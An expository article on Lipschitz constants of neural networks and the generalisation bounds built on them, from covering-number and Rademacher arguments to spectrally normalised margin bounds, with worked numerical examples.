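# Lipschitz constants of neural networks and complexity bounds under input perturbations

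## What a Lipschitz constant and a complexity bound are

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, passes it through a series of simple steps called layers, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. Its Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores can change when the image changes. Researchers want this limit partly to guard against small, deliberate changes to the input that cause a network to make mistakes. They also use it in complexity bounds, which are proven limits on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data.

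### The constant and the slope

In symbols, the condition is ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v, where the double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the length of a list of numbers. The function 3x + 1 has L = 3. The function x² has no finite constant on the whole line because it keeps getting steeper, but its constant is 2 between 0 and 1, and 20 between 0 and 10. A constant restricted to a region is called a local Lipschitz constant. For networks, the region is usually a small ball around one example, and the constant there can be far below the global one. Continuity alone does not guarantee a finite constant. For example, the square root is continuous between 0 and 1 but has no finite constant there, because its slope grows without limit near 0.

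In these examples the constant comes from the slope, and the same method works for functions with many inputs. The gradient of a function with one output is the list of its slopes along each input coordinate. In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state that L equals the supremum of the gradient's Euclidean length on a convex domain, which is one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that many networks apply inside their layers, is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4, so L = 1/4. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work had given the value as 1, which is a valid upper bound but four times the true value.

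If the domain is not convex, the largest gradient norm gives only a lower bound on L. Suppose a function equals 0 for inputs from 0 to 1, equals 5 for inputs from 2 to 3, and is undefined elsewhere. Its slope is zero throughout its domain, but the inputs 1 and 2 are a distance 1 apart and their outputs differ by 5, so L = 5.

When a function has several outputs, the Jacobian replaces the gradient. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every output along every input, and its size is measured by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector in Euclidean length. For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) turns the vector (1, 1), of length 1.41, into (3, 9), of length 9.49, which is a stretch of 6.71. It turns (1, −1), which has the same length, into (3, −1), of length 3.16, a stretch of 2.24. The largest stretch in any direction is 6.71, because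 the square of the spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, which here has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5, and √45 = 6.71.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector. The vector cancels when you subtract one output from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives the product bound, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

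### Why the norm matters

Euclidean length, or the ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of squares. Work on perturbed inputs often uses the ℓ∞ norm instead, which is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. For example, in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) let an adversary move an input anywhere within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. A Lipschitz constant depends on the norms used for input and output, so it should be quoted with them. The matrix W above has constant 6.71 when both are measured in ℓ2, and 9, its largest row sum of absolute values, when both are measured in ℓ∞. With the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute changes, the constant is 7.

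With images the difference is much larger. A 32 by 32-pixel colour image has three values per pixel, so the input dimension is d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A common limit on perturbations is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which is eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each coordinate can change by up to about 0.031, and all 3,072 can change at once, so the Euclidean length of the perturbation can reach √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. A guarantee for every perturbation of Euclidean length up to 0.5 therefore does not cover all the perturbations this limit allows, even though 0.5 is about sixteen times 8/255.

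The factor √d is a worst case that not every function reaches. The sum of all 3,072 coordinates divided by √3,072 has Lipschitz constant 1 under the Euclidean norm and 55.4 under the ℓ∞ norm. The function that returns only the first coordinate has constant 1 under both. Someone who knows only the Euclidean constant has to assume the full factor of √d.

### From one function to a class of functions

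So far the function was given. Training chooses it from data, and the choice creates a statistical problem. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, for example 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the n training examples. A network that mislabels 1% of its training images and 7% of new ones has a gap of 0.06. (Yin and colleagues, like many others, call this gap the generalisation error.)

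For a function fixed in advance, the gap between training loss and expected loss is ordinary sampling error. But training picks a function because its loss on the sample is low, so the training loss is a biased estimate of the expected loss. The usual remedy, which Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) call crude in *Deep learning*, is to bound the largest gap over every function that training could have picked.

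The effect of doing so is easiest to see when the number of candidates is finite. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove that with N candidate functions and a loss between 0 and 1, the largest gap in either direction is at most √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. The bound grows slowly with N because it depends only on the logarithm of N. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.014 for a single function, 0.023 for a thousand and 0.030 for a million.

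A network with adjustable real numbers as parameters has infinitely many candidates, so N must be replaced with another measure of size. One replacement is the covering number, the fewest balls of radius r needed to cover a set in a given metric. Petersen and Zech show that a cube in q dimensions with coordinates between −B and B needs at most ⌈B/r⌉^q balls in the ℓ∞ norm. For B = 1 and r = 0.2, a square needs 25 balls and a ten-dimensional cube needs 9,765,625. The set can consist of inputs, parameter settings or functions. To cover a set of functions, we choose finitely many of them so that every other function in the set is within r of a chosen one. The finite bound then applies to the chosen functions, and extending it to the whole set adds a small error that depends on r.

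If a function has Lipschitz constant L, it maps any set covered by N balls of radius r to a set that can be covered by N balls of radius Lr. Petersen and Zech apply this to the map from parameters to networks, where the constant bounds how much the network changes relative to a change in its parameters. The constant defined above instead bounds how much the output changes relative to a change in the input. Papers often use the same letter for both, so it is worth checking which one a theorem assumes. Here, L always refers to the constant with respect to the input.

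Rademacher complexity measures the size of a class without a cover. Attach to each of the n training examples a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each function in the class, multiply its value on each example by that example's sign and take the average. Then pick the function with the highest average, and finally average that highest value over all draws of the signs:

Rad = E max over f of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ)

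where zᵢ is the i-th example, σᵢ its random sign and E the expectation over the signs (for infinite classes a supremum replaces the maximum). The quantity is large when, whatever the signs turn out to be, the class contains some function that matches them. Lecture slides from Brown University's *Rademacher Complexity* give the two extremes for functions with values +1 and −1: a single function has complexity 0, and a class that contains every sign pattern on the sample has complexity 1. A case in between takes one line. With two examples and two functions, one always +1 and the other always −1, the best average is 1 when the two signs agree and 0 when they differ, so Rad = 1/2.

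### The standard bound, and when it is worth having

The standard result, which Yin and colleagues quote, applies this complexity to the losses of the functions in the class. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function f in the class satisfies

expected loss of f ≤ training loss of f + 2 · Rad + 3 · √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.018. If Rad were 0.02, a network with a training error of 1% would have an expected error of at most 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 + 0.018 = 0.068, or 6.8%. Only Rad depends on the class, so research in this field concentrates on bounding it.

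Now suppose that for any subset of the training examples, the class contains a function that errs on exactly that subset. Then whatever the signs, some function has loss 1 wherever the sign is plus and loss 0 elsewhere. On average half the signs are plus, so Rad = 1/2, and the term 2 · Rad is already 1. The bound is true but vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 1. A bound is informative only if it is smaller than the value that holds trivially. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the same test, with an error above 100% as its example of a vacuous bound.

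A bound can be informative and still be useless. On a problem with ten equally common classes, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so an error bound of 0.95 is informative but guarantees less than guessing achieves.

Bounds can fail this test even with a fair amount of data. The VC dimension, an older measure of richness, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. The main term in Petersen and Zech's bound for a class of VC dimension k is √(2k · ln(en/k) / n), where n is the number of training examples. With k = 10,000 and n = 50,000, this term is 1.02. Modern networks commonly have far more parameters than training examples. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) write in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that uniform bounds over the whole parameter space are vacuous for such networks.

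A better proof cannot make a uniform bound small over so large a class. Bartlett and colleagues show that the expected worst gap is also at least half the Rademacher complexity, minus a term that shrinks as n grows (their version takes an absolute value inside the maximum and averages over samples). If the complexity is large, some function in the class has a large gap, though it need not be the function that training finds. Leroux and colleagues attribute the failure to models in the class that memorise random noise. A smaller class might exclude those models, and capping L is one way to shrink the class. Whether a cap shrinks it enough has to be checked numerically. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes related bounds, which use the norms of the weight matrices, as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation.

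A cap on L means little without a scale for the scores, which the margin provides. The margin of an example is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network scores an image 4.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and 0.3 for ship, the margin is 1.5 if the image shows a cat and −1.5 if it shows a dog. Multiplying every score by 10 changes no predicted label but makes L and every margin ten times larger. Margin bounds account for this scaling. *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning* (2022) gives a version in which the probability that a new example has a margin of 0 or less is at most the share of training examples with margin at most γ, plus a complexity term divided by γ, plus smaller terms. Raising γ shrinks the complexity term but counts more training examples as failures.

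All these bounds assume that the training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Petersen and Zech give the example of someone who predicts the quality of coffees but never buys one for less than a euro. The data contain no cheap coffee, but this does little harm as long as the buyer's habits stay the same. An adversary who alters each input breaks the assumption, so the altered inputs need separate bounds.

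### Small constant, stable label, invariance

Yin and colleagues list small, imperceptible perturbations as one way to fool a model and simple rotations and translations as another. Protection against one may not protect against the other, and neither is the same as having a small Lipschitz constant.

When a model outputs a single score f(x) whose sign decides the label, flipping the label at x requires the score to change by at least |f(x)|. The input therefore has to move by at least |f(x)|/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. The label's robustness depends on this ratio, not on L alone. For example, the functions 0.001x and 1000x assign the same label to every input, although their Lipschitz constants differ by a factor of a million. For both functions, a shift of 0.02 can flip the label at x = 0.01, and no shift smaller than 5 can flip it at x = 5.

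A model is invariant to a set of transformations, such as quarter-turn rotations of an image, if it gives the same output for every transformed version of an input. These versions form the input's orbit. An image's orbit under quarter turns contains four images, unless the image has rotational symmetry. Some models achieve invariance by canonisation, which replaces each input with one fixed representative of its orbit before the model processes it.

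Suppose the only transformation swaps two numbers, so the orbit of (0, 10) is {(0, 10), (10, 0)}. The function 1000(x₁ + x₂) is exactly invariant under the swap, but its Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is about 1,414. The function x₁ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but is not invariant, since swapping (0, 10) changes its output from 0 to 10.

A small constant helps so little here because a transformation that looks slight to a person can move the input a long way. Suppose a 32 by 32 image of alternating black and white columns shifts sideways by one pixel, and the column pushed off one edge returns at the other. Every colour value changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so the image moves a Euclidean distance of 55.4, about 32 times the 1.74 that the 8/255 allowance permits. Even with L = 1, the output may change by as much as 55.4.

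None of these properties implies accuracy. A network that returns the same scores for every input has L = 0, a label that no perturbation can change, and exact invariance under every transformation, but it has only 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.

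## From a Lipschitz constant to a bound by covering the input space

If small changes to a network's input change its loss only slightly, its loss on a training example is roughly its loss on any new input nearby. So if almost every new input has training examples close to it, and each region of the input space has roughly the same share of the training examples as of new inputs, the training loss must be close to the expected loss. *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) turns this idea into a bound that depends on the size of the input space and not on the number of parameters.

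### The proof

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M, and the loss of the trained network, as a function of the example, has Lipschitz constant c. (The network's own Lipschitz constant, L, enters later.) Cover the space of examples with N balls of radius r, where N is the covering number. The balls overlap, so number them and assign each point to the first ball that contains it. This divides the space into at most N disjoint cells. Two points in the same cell both lie within r of the centre of the corresponding ball, so they are at most 2r apart and their losses differ by at most 2cr.

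Let μᵢ be the probability that a new example falls in cell i, qᵢ the share of the n training examples that fell there, and aᵢ the average loss over new examples in that cell. The expected loss is Σ μᵢaᵢ. The proof compares both the expected loss and the training loss with Σ qᵢaᵢ, which weights the true average loss in each cell by the cell's share of the training examples.

Replacing each training example's loss with the average loss aᵢ of its cell changes that example's loss by at most 2cr, so the training loss is within 2cr of Σ qᵢaᵢ. The expected loss is Σ μᵢaᵢ, which differs from Σ qᵢaᵢ by at most M · Σ |qᵢ − μᵢ|.

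The remaining problem is to bound how far the cell frequencies in a sample stray from the true probabilities, which does not involve the network. Xu and Mannor use the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality, under which Σ |qᵢ − μᵢ| reaches λ with probability at most 2^N · e^(−nλ²/2). The factor 2^N counts the possible collections of cells. The cells that are over-represented in the sample have a combined excess of exactly half of Σ |qᵢ − μᵢ|, so if the sum reaches λ, some collection has an excess of at least λ/2. For any one fixed collection, the probability of this is at most e^(−nλ²/2) by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a frequency strays from a probability. Adding up these probabilities over all 2^N collections gives the result.

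Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for λ completes the proof. Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, state the theorem in this form, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

|expected loss − training loss| ≤ 2cr + M · √((2N ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

We call 2cr the width term, since it comes from the width of the cells, and the rest of the bound the sampling term. Smaller cells reduce the width term but increase N, which increases the sampling term.

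The sampling term is twice as large as it needs to be. Suppose four cells have true probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and sample frequencies 0.45, 0.28, 0.19 and 0.08. The absolute deviations add up to 0.10, but the excess of 0.05 in the first cell balances a total shortfall of 0.05 in the other three, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the resulting error is at most 0.05. Halving the sampling term cuts the number of examples needed for a given sampling error to a quarter. The figures below use the theorem as stated.

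The argument about frequencies doesn't depend on which function training picks, so the theorem holds for all functions simultaneously, and c can be measured on the finished network. But the cells must be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. Xu and Mannor allow N to depend on the data if ln(N(N+1)/δ) replaces ln(1/δ), which increases the bound only slightly. They also extend the argument to some kinds of dependent data, such as successive observations of a moving robot. The sampling term then contains a fourth root instead of a square root, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

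### The bound on the unit cube

Suppose the inputs fill the unit cube in d dimensions, with distance measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and assume for now that the input determines the label, so that only inputs need covering. Let c = 1, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, and let each term be at most 0.1. The width term then limits r to 0.05. A ball of this radius is a cube with sides of 0.1, so ten fit along each edge and N = 10^d. In two dimensions, the sampling term is at most 0.1 when n is at least (200 ln 2 + 2 ln 20)/0.01, or about 14,500. Choosing N after seeing the data would raise the required sample size to about 16,300.

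| Dimensions | Cells, c = 1 | Examples, c = 1 | Examples, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 3,400 |
| 2 | 100 | 14,500 | 56,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 139,000 | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 quadrillion |

Each further dimension multiplies the number of cells required by about ten. Doubling c halves the permitted radius, which multiplies the number of cells by 2^d, or by four in two dimensions and about a thousand in ten. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so the theorem would require 10^3,072 cells.

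The number of parameters p does not appear in the theorem. Xu and Mannor point out that the width of the hidden layers doesn't affect their bound for feed-forward networks either, provided the absolute values of the weights entering each unit sum to at most a fixed amount. But their value of c is a product bound. With five layers, a limit of 3 per unit, and activations whose slope never exceeds 1, c = 3⁵ = 243. The settings above then require about 819 million examples, even in two dimensions.

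### From the loss to the classifier

When the label is a function of the input, Sverdlov and colleagues write c as the loss's Lipschitz constant times the sum of the network's constant L and the true labelling function's constant. If the loss has constant 1 and the true function has constant 3, lowering L from 3 to 1 lowers c only from 6 to 4, and a network with L = 0 still has c = 3.

If the same input can have different labels, the cells must also separate the labels. With two labels, N doubles and the number of examples rises from 14,500 to about 28,300.

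Error rates cause another difficulty, because the loss that counts errors jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. The usual solution is to replace it with a ramp loss. For a model with a single score f(x) and labels y = ±1, the margin is y · f(x). The ramp loss is 1 when the margin is 0 or less, 0 when it is at least γ, and linear in between. It is never below the error-counting loss, so an upper bound on its expected value also bounds the error rate. Its slope has magnitude 1/γ between those two points, so c = L/γ. Multiplying the scores and γ by the same factor leaves c unchanged.

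Xu and Mannor also give a version of the bound without a Lipschitz constant. Suppose every training input is more than 0.1 from the decision boundary. The model then predicts a single label throughout any cell of width 0.1 that contains a training input, so the width term disappears. On the unit square with two labels, about 28,300 examples are enough to bring the error rate within 0.1 of the training error. If 5% of the training inputs lie closer to the boundary, the bound rises by 0.05.

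A small L is one way to keep the boundary away from the data. Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) used this in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* to extend the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap, to objects for which only distances are available, such as strings compared by edit distance. Their classifier is a function with the smallest L among those with y · f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example. Flipping a label takes a move of at least |f(x)|/L, and |f(x)| is at least 1 on the training inputs, so each of them is at least 1/L from the boundary.

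For example, suppose the closest pair of training inputs with opposite labels is 0.5 apart. The score has to rise from −1 to 1 over that distance, so L is at least 4. A function with L = 4 exists, and its boundary stays at least 0.25 from every training input. A soft version lets some examples violate the condition but adds a penalty for each violation.

von Luxburg and Bousquet show that the method gives the support vector machine when it may choose only linear functions. With no restriction, one solution is the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input. They bound the generalisation gap through the Rademacher complexity of the set of allowed functions, and suggest restricting that set to avoid overfitting. Without a restriction, the method can fit any labelling of distinct points with some Lipschitz function.

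### The dimension objection

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, concluded that a bound on the Lipschitz constant is not enough for generalisation. They measure capacity by the number of examples needed for training and test error to be close. From the two lines of work above, they obtain a capacity that can grow like (L/γ)^d. If L comes from the product bound, this capacity is also exponential in depth. For example, ten layers, each with spectral norm 2, give L = 1,024. With γ = 1 and d = 784, the number of pixels in a small greyscale image, the capacity is about 10^2,360. They add that the capacity bounds based on weight norms do not follow merely from a small L.

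The known upper bounds are enormous, and the corners of the unit cube show that a better proof could not remove d and leave a bound that uses only L, γ and n. In the ℓ∞ norm, any two distinct corners are exactly 1 apart. If each corner has a score of +1 or −1, in any pattern, the scores differ by at most 2, so L = 2 suffices on the corners. A standard extension theorem extends the scores to the rest of the cube without raising L.

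In 20 dimensions the cube has 1,048,576 corners, and functions with L = 2 can fit every possible labelling of them with a margin of 1. A training set of 50,000 examples drawn at random from the corners covers fewer than 5% of them. Some function with L = 2 therefore gives the correct label at every corner in the sample and the wrong label at every other corner, so it makes no training errors but is wrong on more than 95% of new examples.

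The objection therefore holds in the worst case, and an informative bound needs some further assumption about the data or the functions. Real data may be much easier to handle than random corners, and two replies to the objection are based on this possibility.

### Data that fill little of the space

The balls only have to cover the region where examples can occur. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 input values, but if its left half is one uniform grey and its right half another, two numbers determine them all. In the ℓ∞ norm, 100 balls of radius 0.05 cover every such image, and the number of examples required falls back to 14,500. If each pixel also carries noise of up to 0.01, 169 balls are enough, and about 24,000 examples are required.

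The doubling dimension extends this idea to curved and irregular sets. It is the smallest k such that, for any ball, 2^k balls of half its radius can cover the part of the set inside it. Repeated halving covers a set of radius R with at most 2^(k · ⌈log₂(R/r)⌉) balls of radius r. The exponent depends on k instead of the number of pixels.

The reply is correct, but at ten cells per direction it helps only when k, the number of directions in which the data vary, is very small. With 50,000 examples and a sampling term of 0.1, the theorem allows at most 356 cells, which covers about two and a half directions. The position, size and rotation of a single object in an image already make four, which would need 1.4 million examples. Ten directions would need 1.4 trillion, the same as a ten-dimensional cube. Computing the bound also requires knowing k, or at least an upper limit on it.

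### Counting only the occupied cells

Xu and Mannor regarded the dependence on N as a weakness of their method and left its improvement as an open problem. No better formula in N alone is possible for all distributions, because, as Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, recount, others had proved a lower bound on the frequency deviations that also grows like √N. Kawaguchi and colleagues avoid this obstacle by using something visible in the sample: the number T of cells that contain at least one training example. For a loss between 0 and 1, their sampling term is at most

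(√2 + 1) · √(T ln(2N/δ) / n) + 2T ln(2N/δ) / n

The total number of cells now appears only inside a logarithm. The hard part of the proof is bounding the probability of landing in a cell that the sample missed, because adding up the errors of all the empty cells would bring √N back. The proof uses the fact that all the probabilities sum to 1. The occupied cells contain 100% of the sample, so if their total true probability is close to that, little is left for the empty cells.

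The improvement is large when the data concentrate in a few cells. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that if the cell probabilities, ranked from largest to smallest, fall off exponentially, T grows only as a power of ln n. For example, suppose that among the ten billion cells of the ten-dimensional cube, the k-th most likely has probability at most e^(−k/10). Their limit on T is then about 169 occupied cells for a sample of 2.8 million, which is large enough for a sampling term of 0.1. The original theorem needs 1.4 trillion examples for the same sampling term.

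The new bound is worse when the data are spread out. In the unit square with all 100 cells occupied, it requires about 516,000 examples, compared with 14,500 for the original, because it has larger constants and an extra logarithm.

Kawaguchi and colleagues tested the idea on standard image collections by comparing T with N. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, which gives 10^784 cells with sides of 0.1, and they report that T is far smaller. This was guaranteed, because T can't exceed the number of images. The bound is informative only if T · ln(2N/δ) is small compared with n. The logarithm is about 1,809, so the sampling term is below 1 only if all 60,000 images fall into at most three cells. Two images share a cell only if they differ by no more than 0.1 at every pixel, so the images occupy more than three cells and the bound is vacuous on these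 data.

They also tried much coarser cells. A random projection reduces each image to three numbers, and they divide that three-dimensional space into 100 cells, of which the images occupy fewer than 30. They describe their bound as significantly tighter here too, but the formulas do not bear this out. With T = 29, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the new sampling term is 0.16 and the original one is 0.049. The new one is smaller only if the images occupy at most two cells. (A refined version of their theorem can be tighter, but it contains the expected loss in each cell, which nobody can observe.)

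The projection also breaks the connection with the Lipschitz constant. Two images can be far apart and still project to the same three numbers, so a small c no longer guarantees that their losses are close. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) makes the related point that the work of Kawaguchi and colleagues improves the part of the bound due to sampling but leaves the role of robustness unchanged. Larger cells reduce T but increase the width term.

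### Is the gap proportional to L?

With the cells fixed, the covering theorem's bound is 2cr plus a sampling term that does not contain c, so halving c does not halve the bound. The theorem therefore does not support the shorthand in Luo and colleagues' review, in which the generalisation gap is proportional to the Rademacher complexity and the Rademacher complexity is of order L.

If we choose r to minimize the bound for a given n, the bound scales roughly as c^(d/(d+2)) · n^(−1/(d+2)). Doubling c then multiplies the bound by about 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.78 in ten. Halving the bound with c fixed takes 2^(d+2) times as many examples, which is 16 times as many in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in ten. Reporting only L omits this dependence on n and d, which determines whether the bound is informative.

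The generalisation gap is not proportional to L either. A network that always outputs "cat" has L = 0, but if 9% of the training images and 10% of new images show something else, its gap is 0.01. The functions 0.001x and 1000x have Lipschitz constants of 0.001 and 1000, but they have the same gap in error rate because they assign the same labels. Xu and Mannor prove that a weak form of robustness is necessary for generalisation, but it concerns average losses over whole samples and does not require a small L.

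Luo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity of √2 · L · max ‖x‖₁, where the maximum is over the inputs in the sample. For a 32 by 32 colour image with an average pixel value of 0.5, ‖x‖₁ is 1,536, so with L = 1 the bound is at least 2,172. The bound is the same for a hundred such images as for a hundred million, because the derivation replaces every randomly signed term with its absolute value. Rademacher complexity usually falls as the sample size n grows because positive and negative terms cancel, and this step removes the cancellation. Read literally, the derivation also concerns a single fixed function, whose Rademacher complexity is 0 whatever its Lipschitz constant.

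For linear scores, the shorthand is much closer to the truth. If f(x) = w · x with ‖w‖ ≤ L, and all inputs have Euclidean length at most R, the Rademacher complexity is at most LR/√n in any number of dimensions. But here L restricts the weights directly, and linear functions are a tiny part of all the functions with the same Lipschitz constant. In four dimensions, there are 65,536 ways to assign two labels to the 16 corners of the cube. Lipschitz functions with L = 2 in the ℓ∞ norm can fit all of these labellings with a margin of 1, whereas linear functions can fit only 1,882, even with an added constant and weights of any size.

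## Bounds computed from the norms of the layers

Limits on the weights avoid the dimension objection for linear functions, and they can do the same for neural networks. A network is a chain of linear layers, each followed by a simple fixed function called an activation. If we limit the weights of these layers, we only need to cover the outputs that such networks can produce on the n training inputs, rather than the input space.

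### The spectrally normalised margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved the best-known bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network of a given shape and every γ > 0 satisfy

error rate on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + O(‖X‖ · C · ln H / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ) / n))

where the O hides a constant and some further logarithms. ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs, which is √n if every input has length 1. H is the largest number of values in any layer, including the input. C is the spectral complexity of the network, which for D layers is

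C = (ρ₁s₁ · ρ₂s₂ · … · ρ_D s_D) · (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

Here sᵢ is the spectral norm of the i-th weight matrix and ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation that follows it. The most common activation, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has ρ = 1. The first factor of C is therefore the product bound on L.

The second factor depends on bᵢ, the distance between the i-th weight matrix and a reference matrix chosen before training. Bartlett and colleagues measure this distance in the (2,1) norm, which is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of the difference. Each row holds the weights that enter one unit of the layer. If the weight matrix has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) and the reference matrix is zero, then b = 3 + 6.40 = 9.40. The spectral norm s of this weight matrix is 6.71, so b/s = 1.40.

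The zero matrix is a reasonable reference for an ordinary network. For residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix, which makes bᵢ small for a layer that barely changes its input. The bound does not include the number of parameters, and the width of the layers appears explicitly only in a logarithm. But each extra layer adds a factor to the product and a term to the sum.

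### How the proof works

The proof starts with a single layer. A weight matrix with (2,1) norm at most b is a weighted average of simple matrices, each with only one non-zero entry. Drawing k of these simple matrices at random, according to their weights, and taking the plain average of the draws gives an approximation whose error falls as 1/√k. It takes k = (b‖X‖/r)² draws to bring the layer's outputs on the whole sample X within a Euclidean distance r of the true ones. A layer with d inputs and m outputs has 2dm such simple matrices, counting both signs, so at most (2dm)^k different averages are possible. Together, these averages cover all the outputs the layer can produce on the sample, to within r.

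For example, suppose every input has length 1, b = 20, and we accept a root-mean-square error of 1 per example. Then k = 400. With 3,072 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the logarithm of the number of averages is about 6,260. Doubling the number of inputs adds only 400 · ln 2 ≈ 277 to this logarithm, whereas doubling the dimension in the covering theorem for the unit cube doubles the logarithm of the number of cells.

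If we replace one layer with the nearest member of its cover, the later layers multiply the resulting error by at most the product of their Lipschitz constants. With five ReLU layers of spectral norm 2, an error of 0.01 in the first layer's output can grow to at most 0.01 × 2⁴ = 0.16 in the final scores, and the same error in the fourth layer's output can grow to at most 0.02. If each of the five layers adds an error of 0.01 to its own output, the total error in the final scores is at most 0.31.

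This step also explains the form of C. The earlier layers can enlarge the inputs to layer i by up to the product of their spectral norms, and the later layers can enlarge the errors made at layer i by up to the product of theirs. The contribution of layer i therefore contains the product of all the spectral norms with sᵢ replaced by bᵢ, which equals the full product times bᵢ/sᵢ. The powers 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the permitted error among the layers to make the combined cover as small as possible.

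The last step uses this cover to bound the Rademacher complexity. The ramp loss has slope 1/γ, so a cover of the scores is also a cover of the losses, with its radius scaled in proportion to 1/γ. Dudley's entropy integral then bounds the Rademacher complexity by integrating the square root of the log covering number over all radii. Inserting the result into the standard Rademacher bound gives the theorem.

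### A worked example with five layers

In a network of five ReLU layers, each with spectral norm 2 and a distance of 20 from its reference matrix (ten times the spectral norm), the product of the spectral norms is 2⁵ = 32. The second factor is (5 × 10^(2/3))^(3/2) = 111.8, so C = 3,578 if every input has length 1. With n = 50,000, dividing C by √n = 223.6 gives a main term of 16/γ, before constants and logarithms. The bound is therefore vacuous unless most training examples have margins above 16.

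With a reference of zero, scaling up the last layer's weights does not change C/γ, because the layer's spectral norm grows as fast as the margins and the ratio b/s stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that the norms are essential for this reason. Without them, scaling up the weights could make the bound arbitrarily small, and it would be false.

The Lipschitz constant also limits how large the margins can be. The networks that the theorem covers give scores of zero for an input of zero, so an input of length 1 gives a vector of scores with Euclidean length at most 32. Two scores can then differ by at most 32√2. So the main term in the example can't be lower than 16/(32√2), or about 0.35. The table repeats the calculation for other networks, again without constants and logarithms.

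| Layers | Spectral norm | b/s | Main term | Largest possible margin | Lowest possible main term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 16/γ | 45 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0.5/γ | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 1,448/γ | 1,448 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 512 | 819/γ | 45 | 18 |

Halving every spectral norm reduces the main term from 16/γ to 0.5/γ, but it also shrinks the possible margins by the same factor. The ratio b/s matters more, and ten is a low value for it. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix of independent, normally distributed weights has a ratio of about 512 if the reference is zero.

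The constants and logarithms in the proof also increase 16/γ to more than 6,000/γ if no layer in the first network has more than 1,024 values. Since the margins can't exceed 45, the bound is vacuous for this network, however well the network fits the data.

A better proof might improve the constants or the second factor, but it could not remove the product of spectral norms. Bartlett and colleagues show that the Rademacher complexity of the class of ReLU networks for which this product is at most a given value is at least proportional to that value. Getting a smaller bound therefore requires either restricting the networks further or using more information about how they act on the data.

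### True and random labels

A vacuous bound can still be useful if it is larger for networks that generalise badly. Bartlett and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. They trained the network once with the true labels and once with random labels, without weight decay or other regularisation. A large network can fit random labels perfectly, but what it learns doesn't help it classify new images. In their plot, the generalisation gap is about 0.3 with true labels and 0.9 with random ones.

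A measure that depends only on the architecture, such as the VC dimension, has the same value whether a network is trained on true or random labels. The product of the spectral norms was larger with random labels, as was the gap between training and test error, but the product kept growing during training after the gap had levelled off. The margins also grew, and when Bartlett and colleagues divided the product by the margin, the result fell slightly instead of growing.

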